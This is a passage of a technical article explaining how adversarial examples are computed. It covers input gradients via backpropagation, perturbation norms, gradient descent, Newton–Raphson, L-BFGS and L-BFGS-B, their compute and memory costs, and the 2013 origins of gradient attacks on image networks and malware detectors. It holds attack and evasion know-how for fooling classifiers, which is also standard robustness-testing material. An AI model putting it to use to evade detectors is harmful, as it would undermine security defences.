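# Crafting adversarial examples with backpropagation, gradient descent and L-BFGS, and what iterative generation costs

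## What an adversarial example is and how backpropagation reaches the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or one the attacker chose. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, had classified correctly. They shifted the photograph's colour values by an amount equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image encoding. A person could not see the difference, but the network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon.

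Attackers compute such a change rather than finding it by eye. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from training. Anyone who has the weights can use backpropagation, the same procedure used to train the network, to calculate how much a small change to each number in the input would change the output. The attacker gives the results to an optimiser, a general-purpose method for increasing or decreasing a quantity, which then adjusts the input.

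Attacks on simpler models came first. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004 and the use of gradients to 2013, when two groups discovered it independently. Researchers have since attacked speech recognisers, malware detectors and text models in similar ways. Defenders run the same computations to measure how fragile a model is and to produce examples for training a sturdier one. A single computation takes little compute, and the heavy computation discussed later comes from repeating it over many steps and inputs.

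### The attacker's problem

The original input x is a list of n numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to it and submits x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong class t chosen in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard the untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x.

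Computing derivatives requires the network's architecture and weights. Carlini and Wagner, like most papers in the field, call an attack with that access white-box. NIST's stricter definition also requires access to the training data, so an attacker who has the weights but not the data falls into an intermediate "gray-box" category. Once the weights are known, however, the training data are not needed to compute the derivatives. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the network's outputs.

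How slight is "slightly"? Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require that the altered input still resemble a valid one to a human. An optimiser cannot work with that, so attackers measure δ with a norm, a formula for the size of a list of numbers. Three are common:

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared components.
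- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single component.
- The L0 norm is the number of components that change at all (for colour images, some papers count pixels instead).

The choice of norm strongly affects the measured size of a perturbation. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing one of them from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 under all three norms. Changing every one by 1/255, which nobody would notice, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.004, an L2 norm of about 2 and an L0 norm of 268,203. The invisible change is therefore about twice as large as the single-number change under L2. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and use all three because earlier work did.

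Every component of x + δ must also stay in its valid range, which is 0 to 1 for a pixel. This is called the box constraint. Image files also store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore the whole-number restriction during the search and round at the end, which slightly weakens the resulting example.

The attacker wants a confident error and a small perturbation, and the two wishes conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares attack programs, sort gradient-based attacks by how they settle the conflict. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε and makes the error as bad as possible within it:

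maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Here y is the correct class and the loss is the number that training tries to make small; it is large when the network gives y a low probability. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

For a targeted attack, the first problem becomes minimising the loss for class t, and the condition in the second becomes class(x + δ) = t. For fixed-budget attacks, researchers usually report the success rate, which is the share of inputs on which the attack causes the intended error within ε. For minimum-norm attacks, they usually report the mean or median perturbation size. The median is the budget ε at which half of the attacks succeed.

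### The chain rule, carried one layer further

Neither problem has a formula for its solution when the model is a deep network. The attacker can, however, compute the input gradient exactly. This gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, or of some output score, with respect to each component of x, with the weights held fixed. It gives the slope of the loss in every input direction.

A typical layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds constants called biases, and passes each result z through a fixed function σ, the activation. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The forward pass applies the layers in order, from the input to the loss.

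Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus applied to these layers in reverse. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's final outputs. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) sets out what happens at each layer, from the last to the first:

1. Multiply each component of the derivative by the slope of the activation, σ′(z). For ReLU the slope is 1 where z was positive and 0 elsewhere. The result is the derivative with respect to z.
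2. Multiply that by the transpose of W. The result is the derivative with respect to the layer's input, which is the output of the layer before it.

After step 2 at the first layer there is no earlier layer, and the derivative is the input gradient.

At each layer, training also multiplies the derivative from step 1 by the values that entered the layer on the forward pass, which gives the derivative with respect to the weights. Textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) tend to present backpropagation as a method for computing these weight gradients. Training adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed, so the calculation can stop at the first layer's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input x, so the attack skips the weight gradients and carries the derivative calculation through to x.

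### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

s = 2·h1 − 3·h2

The network outputs "class A" when s is positive and "class B" when s is negative. At x = (1, 1), the forward pass gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so s = 4 − 3 = 1 and the output is "class A".

The backward pass starts with the derivatives of s with respect to h1 and h2, which are 2 and −3. Both units received positive numbers, so both slopes are 1 and step 1 leaves these derivatives unchanged. In step 2, x1 enters both units with weight 1, so its derivative is 2·1 + (−3)·1 = −1. x2 enters the first unit with weight −1 and the second with weight 1, so its derivative is 2·(−1) + (−3)·1 = −5. The input gradient is (−1, −5).

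Both components are negative, so raising either input lowers the score, and x2 has five times the effect of x1. If the attacker raises both by 0.2, the predicted change in the score is 0.2·(−1) + 0.2·(−5) = −1.2. The forward pass at (1.2, 1.2) confirms this, giving h1 = 2, h2 = 1.4 and s = 4 − 4.2 = −0.2, so the class flips to B.

Both of the attacker's problems have exact answers here, because the score near (1, 1) is 7 − x1 − 5·x2. Within an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the perturbation (0.2, 0.2) lowers the score the most. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the boundary s = 0 raises both inputs by 1/6, or about 0.167. The smallest L2 perturbation moves along the gradient to (1.04, 1.19), a distance of 0.196. Under L0, changing one component is enough, because raising x2 alone by more than 0.2 flips the class.

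The box constraint can make this attack impossible. If x1 and x2 were pixel values limited to the range 0 to 1, neither could increase from the starting point (1, 1). The lowest score within those limits is 1, at the starting point, so no adversarial example would exist.

An attack on a classifier usually differentiates a loss instead of a raw score, which adds one factor to the chain rule. With the standard logistic loss for class A, log(1 + e^(−s)), the derivative with respect to s at s = 1 is −0.269. Multiplying this by the score's gradient, (−1, −5), gives a loss gradient of (0.269, 1.345). The two gradients point in opposite directions because raising the loss lowers the score.

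The gradient is accurate only near the input where it was computed. At (0.4, 0.4) the second unit receives −0.2, so its output and slope are both zero and the gradient becomes (2, −2). Raising both inputs equally now has no effect on the score until their sum passes 1. Large networks contain many units that switch on and off this way, so most attacks recompute the gradient after each step.

### The cost of one gradient

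We can roughly estimate the arithmetic in each pass by counting multiplications by weights. The forward pass through the small network uses six, four in the first layer and two in the second. The backward pass to the input uses the same six weights once each. In general, step 2 multiplies by the transpose of the matrix used in the forward pass, so it needs about as much arithmetic. Computing weight gradients takes another product of the same size in each layer. A backward pass therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes in training, and about as much as one in an attack.

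*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) separates the two halves of the backward pass so that they can be scheduled independently when a model is trained across many processors. The paper counts the operations in one layer of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. With s for the length of the text, b for the number of texts processed together and h for the width of the layer, the forward pass takes sbh(24h + 4s) operations, the input gradient sbh(24h + 8s) and the weight gradient sbh(24h). The input gradient takes slightly more operations than the weight gradient because the attention mechanism multiplies activations by one another, with no weights involved, and both of the resulting derivatives belong to the input half. For one of the models trained in the paper, with h = 4,096 and s = 1,024, the input gradient takes 1.04 times as many operations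 as the forward pass, by these formulas. The work in convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image networks, divides in much the same way, according to *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020).

In training, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass at every layer except the first, according to a layer-by-layer count by the research group Epoch AI. At the first layer the two passes take the same amount, because training does not compute the derivative with respect to the data. An attack has to compute that derivative, which is the only work it does that training omits. The first layer is a small part of the total computation in a deep network, so the extra work hardly matters.

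One input gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes, since it requires a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass of similar size. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) use the same ratio in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, where they estimate that a 20-step attack takes roughly 40 times the computation of an ordinary prediction. The ratio assumes that the attacker skips the weight gradients. According to Qi and colleagues, software has traditionally computed input and weight gradients together in a single backward function. Leaving the weight gradients switched on raises the total to about three forward passes. The backward pass also requires extra memory, because it reuses values that the forward pass must store. Cinà and colleagues compare attacks under a limit on forward and backward passes rather than steps, because some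 attacks use several passes per step.

The slopes can also be estimated without calculus, by raising each input component in turn by a small amount and running the network to see how far the score moves. On the small network, raising x1 by 0.1 takes the score from 1 to 0.9, and raising x2 by 0.1 takes it to 0.5, so the slopes are −1 and −5. This takes three forward passes, one for the original score and one for each component. A photograph has far more components and so needs far more passes.

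| Way of obtaining the gradient at a 299 × 299 colour image | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation to the input only | about 2 |
| Backpropagation with weight gradients as well | about 3 |
| Raising one component at a time | 268,204 |
| Raising and lowering each component in turn | 536,406 |

The gap arises because the problem has many inputs and one output. Any method that propagates changes forward through the network must do so once per variable. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) makes this point about weights, and it applies equally to pixels. Backpropagation starts from the single output and computes every derivative in one backward pass.

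Black-box attackers cannot backpropagate through the model, so some estimate the gradient from its scores, an approach called zeroth-order optimisation. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That is far too few to test each component of a photograph separately, so an attack can evidently work with much less than the full gradient.

### Why random noise is a poor substitute

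Testing a random perturbation takes one forward pass and requires no access to the weights. This works fairly well on the two-input network, because one of the four ways to move both inputs up or down by 0.2 flips the class. It works less well as the number of inputs grows.

For a linear score w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, the gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker lowers the score as far as possible by moving every component by ε against the sign of its weight. The score drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε·m·n if m is their average size. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the fact that this drop grows with n while the largest change to any one component stays at ε.

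If the signs are random instead, some moves lower the score and others raise it, and on average they cancel. The net change has a typical size (standard deviation) of ε·m·√n when the weights are of equal size, and half the time it has the wrong sign. The gradient's signs are therefore more effective by a factor of √n, or about 518 for the 299 × 299 image (less if a few weights dominate). To match a gradient perturbation that moves each colour value by 1/255, random signs would typically have to move each value by about twice the whole range from black to white, which the box constraint rules out.

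Real networks are not linear, but the square-root relationship still approximately holds. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that noise in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the class. The proof covers linear classifiers and extends to any classifier whose decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, is flat enough near the input. If an attacker searches for the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(n/m), so a subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length. On four image networks, with subspaces between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension, the average measured ratio was within 10% of the prediction.

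Sutton, Zhou and colleagues tested noise more directly in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). On ResNet50, a standard image network, a gradient attack succeeded on 94.2% of the test images. For each of those images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. At least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer for only 2.5% of those images. On small images with 3,072 components, using networks that each separated only two classes, the median was about 41%.

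The second number is a reason not to take the linear picture too literally. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of random noise crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. With 3,072 components and noise ten times as long as the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, the chance that at least one of 2,000 draws crosses it would be only a few in 100,000. The observed rate was far higher, so either the real boundaries bend towards the data or the gradient attack had not found the smallest perturbation. Random noise works better than the theory implies but still far worse than the gradient, especially on the largest images.

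Training on random noise also did little to defend networks in tests by Goodfellow and colleagues. After they trained networks on digits with random noise added, a gradient attack still fooled the networks 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of noise. Training on gradient-made examples lowered the rate to 17.9%.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that errors in noise and adversarial examples are closely related. For a linear model, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the exact distance to the boundary. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per component causes errors 1% of the time, an adversarial example lies at a distance of about 0.23, whatever the dimension. This is compatible with the earlier result, because on a 299 × 299 colour image that noise has a length of about 52, some 220 times the distance to the boundary.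 A modest error rate under noise is therefore good evidence that an adversarial example is close by, but it gives little help in finding one.

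## Gradient descent, Newton–Raphson and L-BFGS as ways to minimise a function

An input gradient describes the function only near the point where the attacker computed it, so an optimiser uses a series of gradients. It picks a direction, decides how far to move, and starts again from the new point. Attackers took their optimisers from numerical analysis, where most had been in use for decades.

Here, f is the function to minimise and x is the list of n numbers the optimiser may change. In an attack, x would be the altered image and f would measure how far the network is from making the desired error. To maximise a function, the optimiser minimises its negative.

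Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, writes the main methods in a single form:

x ← x − α·D·∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient at the current point, α is a positive number called the step size, and D is an n × n matrix. In gradient descent, D is the identity matrix. Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS and L-BFGS use an estimate of that inverse built from gradients alone. If D is positive definite, meaning that v·Dv is positive for every nonzero vector v, a short enough step lowers f unless the gradient is already zero.

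### Gradient descent and the step size

The update rule for gradient descent is

x ← x − α·∇f(x).

A function f falls fastest in the direction of its negative gradient. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a property called L-smoothness, then a gradient descent step with step size α lowers f by at least α(1 − αL/2) times the squared length of the gradient. Any step size below 2/L therefore lowers f unless the gradient is zero, and the guaranteed decrease is largest at 1/L.

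A function of two variables shows why this can still be slow:

f(x1, x2) = ½(x1² + 100·x2²)

Its graph is a long, narrow valley with the minimum at (0, 0). The gradient is (x1, 100·x2), so each step multiplies x1 by 1 − α and x2 by 1 − 100α. The search converges only if both factors are between −1 and 1, which requires α to be below 0.02. At α = 0.021, x2 changes sign and grows by 10% at every step. The steep x2 direction therefore limits α to values at which x1 shrinks by less than 2% per step.

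The best fixed step size is 2/101, or about 0.0198, which makes the two factors equal in size. Each step multiplies x1 by 99/101 and x2 by −99/101, so the point zigzags across the valley and its distance from the minimum shrinks by about 2%. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 346 steps. A step size of 0.01 needs 688 steps to shrink x1 by the same factor.

*Acceleration Methods* (2021) derives a worst-case factor per step of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for any quadratic function with a minimum, where the condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. In this example, κ is 100. There is one variable at each extreme of curvature, so every starting point is a worst case. In larger problems, the components with intermediate curvature shrink faster.

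Gradient descent is slow on large problems when the curvature differs widely between directions. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) points out that it converges in a single step when the curvature is the same in every direction, and this holds even for a million variables. Kia (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients*, calls gradient descent a poor choice beyond a few hundred variables, but the number of variables is not the direct cause of the slowness. The number of steps also depends on the accuracy required. Halving the error in the example takes only 35 steps, and an attacker who just needs to cross a decision boundary may not need an accurate minimum.

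Momentum improves gradient descent with little extra computation. It adds a fraction of the previous move to each new one, which cancels some of the zigzag and builds up speed along the valley. One version, the Chebyshev method, sets the step size and the momentum from the largest and smallest curvatures and needs 38 steps on the example. *Acceleration Methods* also shows that, when there are many variables, no method that moves only along combinations of the gradients it has computed can guarantee a substantially better result on quadratics with the same range of curvatures.

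For a neural network, the attacker does not know the largest curvature and has to choose α by trial or by a rule. Some rules adapt the step as the search proceeds. AdaGrad, for instance, divides it by the accumulated size of past gradients. Another option is a line search, which tests several step lengths along the chosen direction d. The Armijo rule starts with a long step and keeps shortening it by a fixed factor until

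f(x + αd) ≤ f(x) + σ·α·∇f(x)·d,

where σ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last term is the change that the slope predicts, so the rule accepts a step once f has fallen by at least the fraction σ of the prediction. In an attack, each trial costs one forward pass.

### Newton's step for a minimum

Newton's method also takes account of how the slope changes. It starts from the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates f near x by a quadratic function of the step p:

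f(x + p) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·p + ½ p·Hp

H is the Hessian at x. The gradient of the right-hand side with respect to p is ∇f(x) + Hp. Setting it to zero gives Newton's step:

p = −H⁻¹∇f(x)

In the example, H has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H divides the first component by 1 and the second by 100, so the step is (−x1, −x2). This single step reaches the minimum from any starting point because the second-order Taylor expansion of a quadratic is exact. On other functions, the method recomputes the gradient and Hessian after each step.

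Newton's step leads to the point where the quadratic approximation has zero gradient, which is a minimum only if H is positive definite. The function ½(x1² − x2²) has no minimum, since it falls without limit as x2 grows. It has a saddle point at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the function falls in some directions. Newton's method reaches that saddle point in one step from any starting point, while gradient descent moves away from it unless x2 starts at exactly zero.

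### Newton–Raphson for a zero

The name Newton–Raphson also covers an older and much cheaper use of the same idea, which is finding where a function equals zero. For a function F of one variable, the method follows the tangent line down to the axis:

x ← x − F(x)/F′(x)

For F(x) = x² − 2 and a start at x = 1, Newton–Raphson gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, which is close to the square root of 2. Finding a root this way uses only first derivatives. Minimisation needs second derivatives because it uses the method to find a point where the gradient is zero, and the derivative of the gradient is the Hessian.

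When F has many variables but a single output, the linear approximation F(x) + ∇F(x)·p = 0 has infinitely many solutions. The shortest one in the L2 norm is

p = −F(x)·∇F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖².

The two-input network in the previous section had a score of 1 at the point (1, 1), with gradient (−1, −5). The formula gives p = (1, 5)/26, or about (0.04, 0.19), which is the smallest L2 perturbation reported in that section. DeepFool, an attack described later, repeats this kind of step on deep networks.

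The zero-finding step is also a form of gradient descent. Weissmann describes the Polyak step size, (f(x) − f*)/‖∇f(x)‖², where f* is the lowest value of f. If f* is zero, gradient descent with this step size makes exactly the move above. Knowing that an attack "uses Newton's method" is not enough to estimate how much computation it needs, because a zero-finding step on a single score needs one gradient, while a minimising step needs a matrix of second derivatives.

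### BFGS and the secant equation

Quasi-Newton methods avoid second derivatives by comparing successive gradients. After each move, the optimiser knows the step it took, s, and the resulting change in the gradient, y. (These are the standard letters in optimisation and have nothing to do with the score s and the class y of the previous section.) On a quadratic function, the Hessian satisfies Hs = y exactly. A quasi-Newton method requires its estimate B of the Hessian to satisfy the same relation, called the secant equation:

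B·s = y

With one variable, this determines B completely, as the change in slope divided by the distance moved. With n variables, it supplies n equations for the n(n + 1)/2 independent entries of a symmetric matrix, so many matrices fit. Methods differ in which one they choose. BFGS takes its name from Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, who arrived at it independently in 1970. It keeps the previous estimate and adds two simple corrections. The direct form updates an estimate G of the inverse Hessian, so that no system of equations has to be solved:

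G_new = (I − ρ·s·yᵀ)·G·(I − ρ·y·sᵀ) + ρ·s·sᵀ, with ρ = 1/(y·s)

Multiplying both sides by y confirms that the formula satisfies the secant equation in inverse form, G_new·y = s. The right-hand bracket maps y to zero, and the last term maps it to s.

If G is positive definite and y·s is positive, G_new is positive definite as well, as *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* (2026) notes. The requirement that y·s be positive is called the curvature condition. It means that the slope along the step has risen, as it does when a ball rolls towards the bottom of a bowl. On a function that is not bowl-shaped this can fail, so the line search has to enforce it. The usual test is the pair of Wolfe conditions:

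f(x + αd) ≤ f(x) + c1·α·∇f(x)·d

∇f(x + αd)·d ≥ c2·∇f(x)·d

Common values are 0.0001 for c1 and 0.9 for c2. The first condition is the Armijo rule, which rejects steps that do not lower f enough. The second rejects steps so short that the downhill slope is still almost as steep as at the start, and any step that passes it has a positive y·s. Checking the second condition requires the gradient at the trial point, so each trial takes an attacker about as much compute as two forward passes instead of one.

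A BFGS update takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for solving Newton's equations, but the method still stores an n × n matrix.

### L-BFGS and the two-loop recursion

Limited-memory BFGS, or L-BFGS, never forms the matrix G. It keeps the m most recent pairs (s, y) and uses them to compute the product of G and the gradient, which is all the search requires. Nocedal described the method in 1980. Liu and Nocedal (1989), in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization*, call its implementation almost identical to that of BFGS, except that it stores the corrections separately and deletes the oldest when space runs out.

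The standard procedure for the product is the two-loop recursion, given here in the version that Kia uses:

```
q = gradient at the current point

for each stored pair (s, y), from newest to oldest:
    rho = 1 / (y·s)
    a   = rho * (s·q)          # keep rho and a for this pair
    q   = q - a*y

gamma = (s·y) / (y·y)          # from the newest pair
r     = gamma * q

for each stored pair (s, y), from oldest to newest:
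    b = rho * (y·r)
    r = r + (a - b)*s

direction d = -r
```

The first loop applies the right-hand brackets of the BFGS formula one after another, and the second applies the left-hand brackets and adds the final terms. Between the loops, the method multiplies by the number gamma instead of BFGS's starting matrix. Gamma is a rough estimate of the inverse curvature, and Liu and Nocedal found that this simple scaling could greatly speed up the method. When there are no stored pairs yet, the direction is the negative gradient.

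A full iteration of L-BFGS has four parts:

1. Compute the direction d with the two-loop recursion.
2. Search along d for a step length that meets the Wolfe conditions, trying a length of 1 first.
3. Move to the new point, store the new pair and discard the oldest if there are now more than m.
4. Stop if the gradient is close enough to zero, and otherwise repeat.

The recursion takes about 4mn operations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning via L-BFGS Optimization* (2018). For a 299 × 299 colour image and ten pairs, that is about 11 million, far fewer than the billions in a forward pass through a large image network. Most of the computation in an L-BFGS attack therefore goes into gradients, including those at trial points that the line search rejects.

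Liu and Nocedal found that, on a set of standard test problems, L-BFGS usually needed fewer function evaluations than an earlier limited-memory method and made better use of extra memory. Storing more correction pairs usually helped, but with diminishing returns. Full BFGS usually needed the fewest evaluations, and a method that exploited the structure of the function was clearly better on some problems. Zou, Navon and colleagues (1993), in *Numerical Experience with Limited-Memory Quasi-Newton and Truncated Newton Methods*, reported that L-BFGS performed best overall among the limited-memory quasi-Newton methods they tested, on problems that included oceanography and meteorology. These results explain why L-BFGS became a default choice for large smooth problems, but they do not cover neural networks.

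### The first L-BFGS steps on the example

At the point (100, 1) on the same valley function, the gradient is (100, 100). If L-BFGS starts there, it has no stored pairs yet, so its first direction is the negative gradient. A step length of 1 would lead to (0, −99) and raise f from 5,050 to about 490,000, so the line search has to shorten it. If the search finds the exact lowest point along the line, the step length from this start is 2/101. That happens to be the best fixed step for gradient descent too, so both methods arrive at (98.02, −0.98).

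L-BFGS now has one pair. The step s is −1.98 times (1, 1), and the change in gradient y is −1.98 times (1, 100). The new gradient is (98.02, −98.02). The two-loop recursion runs as follows:

- The first loop gives a = 0, because the new gradient is perpendicular to the last step. This always happens after an exact line search.
- The scaling gamma is 101/10,001, or about 0.0101, which turns the gradient into (0.99, −0.99).
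- The second loop gives b = 0.49 and changes r to (1.96, −0.0196).

With a single pair, L-BFGS therefore gives the direction (−1.96, 0.0196), which points straight at the minimum from the current point, (98.02, −0.98). The negative gradient at that point is directed mostly across the valley.

The length still needs correcting, because gamma reflects mainly the steep direction. A step of length 1 covers only 2% of the distance to the minimum. It lowers f, but it fails the second Wolfe condition because the slope is still 98% of what it was. The line search must lengthen the step and will accept any length from about 5 to 100. The minimum is at a length of 50, and an exact search finishes there, on the second step.

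A more typical line search might double the step length until a value passes its test, and stop at 8, which would put the point 16% of the way to the minimum. L-BFGS would then have two pairs, which determine the inverse Hessian exactly for this function. The third step would therefore be Newton's step, and a length of 1 would reach the minimum.

This is far better than 346 steps, but the example is easier than most because it has only two variables. L-BFGS moves along combinations of gradients it has already computed, so the limit from *Acceleration Methods* applies to it. On a quadratic with many variables and a condition number of 100, no such method can guarantee a thousandfold reduction in many fewer than 38 steps. L-BFGS often does better on particular problems, but a few stored pairs cannot describe the curvature in thousands of directions.

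### Memory for a photograph

The Hessian for a 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203² entries, or about 71.9 billion. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take 288 GB, or 144 GB if only half of the symmetric matrix is kept. L-BFGS with ten stored pairs needs 20 vectors of 268,203 entries each, which take 21 MB.

| Method | Main storage for the image | Steps on the two-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best fixed step | 1 vector, 1.1 MB | 346 |
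| Chebyshev method (momentum) | 2 vectors, 2.1 MB | 38 |
| Newton's method | Hessian, 288 GB | 1 |
| BFGS, exact line search | estimate of the inverse Hessian, 288 GB | 2 |
| L-BFGS with 10 pairs, exact line search | 20 vectors, 21 MB | 2 |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, made the same calculation for a 256 × 256 colour image and got 144 gigabytes in binary units, or about 155 GB in the decimal units used here. They cite this memory requirement as a reason most attacks don't use second-order information. Their own attack changes only a limited number of pixels to keep the matrix small.

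Newton's method would also have to compute the entries. One way is to raise each pixel value slightly and see how the gradient changes, which takes 268,204 gradients, or roughly 536,000 forward passes, for a single step. Solving the equations would then take on the order of 10¹⁶ operations. L-BFGS avoids both computations, but it uses a lot of memory when an attacker processes many images at once. A batch of 100 needs 2.1 GB for the pairs, compared with 107 MB for the gradients alone.

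### Box constraints and L-BFGS-B

None of these methods keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The obvious fix is to clip any value that leaves the range. This works with gradient descent if the steps are short, but it can ruin a step that relies on curvature. Consider

f(x1, x2) = 50(x1 − 2·x2)² + ½(x1 − 2)²,

with both variables limited to the range 0 to 1. At (0, 0), f is 2. Newton's step leads to the unconstrained minimum at (2, 1), and clipping turns that into (1, 1), where f is 50.5. The step had balanced the two variables against each other, and clipping moved only one of them. The lowest point inside the box is (1, 0.5), where f is 0.5.

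L-BFGS-B, which Byrd, Lu and Nocedal (1995), in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, introduced, handles the limits inside each iteration:

1. It builds a quadratic approximation of f from the stored pairs.
2. It follows the negative gradient from the current point. When a variable reaches its limit, that variable stops and the others continue, so the path bends at each limit. The algorithm stops at the first local minimum of the approximation along this path, called the generalised Cauchy point.
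3. It fixes the variables that are at a limit there and minimises the approximation over the rest. If the result lies outside the box, it shortens the move until it fits.
4. It runs a line search towards the resulting point, computes the new gradient and updates the pairs.

If the approximation has the exact curvature, the first iteration on the example goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0.495), where the whole move stops because x1 has reached its limit. The second iteration holds x1 at 1 and moves x2 to 0.5, which is the correct answer.

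The line search in L-BFGS-B only shortens steps, so it cannot guarantee the curvature condition. When a new pair fails the condition, the algorithm discards that pair and keeps the old ones. Byrd and colleagues organised the calculation so that its main computation grows in proportion to n, as in ordinary L-BFGS. They suggest that m is usually below 10.

### What the methods assume

All of these methods assume that f is smooth, so that the gradient at one point is informative about nearby points. The function |x| is not smooth at its minimum, x = 0. Its slope is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, however close x is to zero. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1, starting at 0.05, therefore alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever.

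Newton and quasi-Newton methods also need useful curvature, and |x| has none on either side of zero. Two points on the same side have the same gradient, so the gradient difference y is zero. Computing ρ in the BFGS formula would then require dividing by zero, so the method can't use the pair. Networks built from ReLU units have scores made of linear pieces like these, so the same problem matters for the later attacks that use curvature.

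Even on a smooth function, none of the methods is guaranteed to find the global minimum unless the function has a special shape. If a function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or stays straight along every line, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Liu and Nocedal proved that L-BFGS converges from any starting point on uniformly convex functions, whose curvature stays above some positive value in every direction. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in the network's input.

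On non-convex functions, the general results for gradient descent guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Weissmann cites a proof that gradient descent with small fixed steps and a random start almost never converges to a saddle point where the function curves downward in some direction. The proof does not limit how long gradient descent may stay near such a point. Under mild conditions, however, once gradient descent comes close enough to an isolated local minimum, it converges to it, even if a much lower point exists elsewhere.

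A local minimum may be good enough for an attacker, since any input that fools the network counts as a success. Finding only a local minimum is a more serious problem for anyone measuring robustness, because the smallest perturbation an optimiser finds gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one that exists, and a failed search does not prove that the network is safe.

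## 2013: the first attacks by gradient descent and L-BFGS

Two groups independently used gradients to attack classifiers in 2013, but they started from different questions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues worked in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, they asked how easily an attacker could get a malicious file past a machine-learning detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied image recognition and wanted to know what deep networks learn. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy's group published the result in December 2013 as *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

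It is hard to say whether Biggio or Szegedy was first. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes their discoveries as concurrent. Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013, but Goodfellow's first written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail. Goodfellow co-authored the Szegedy paper and coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it.

### The lowest score within a distance limit

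Before 2013, attacks on spam filters mostly exploited linear classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight, so the attacker only had to change the words with the largest weights. Many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade, and an experiment by Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm it. They attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), which scores a file by its similarity to selected training examples. The most aggressive strategy they could devise worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, according to Biggio and Roli. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

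Biggio's group saw that an attacker doesn't need to invert the classifier, because its gradient shows which features to change and in which direction. Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote the 2013 paper with them.

The detector in that paper computes a score g(x) from a list of features x. It labels the file malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The attacker starts from a malicious file x0 and solves

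minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x0) ≤ d_max,

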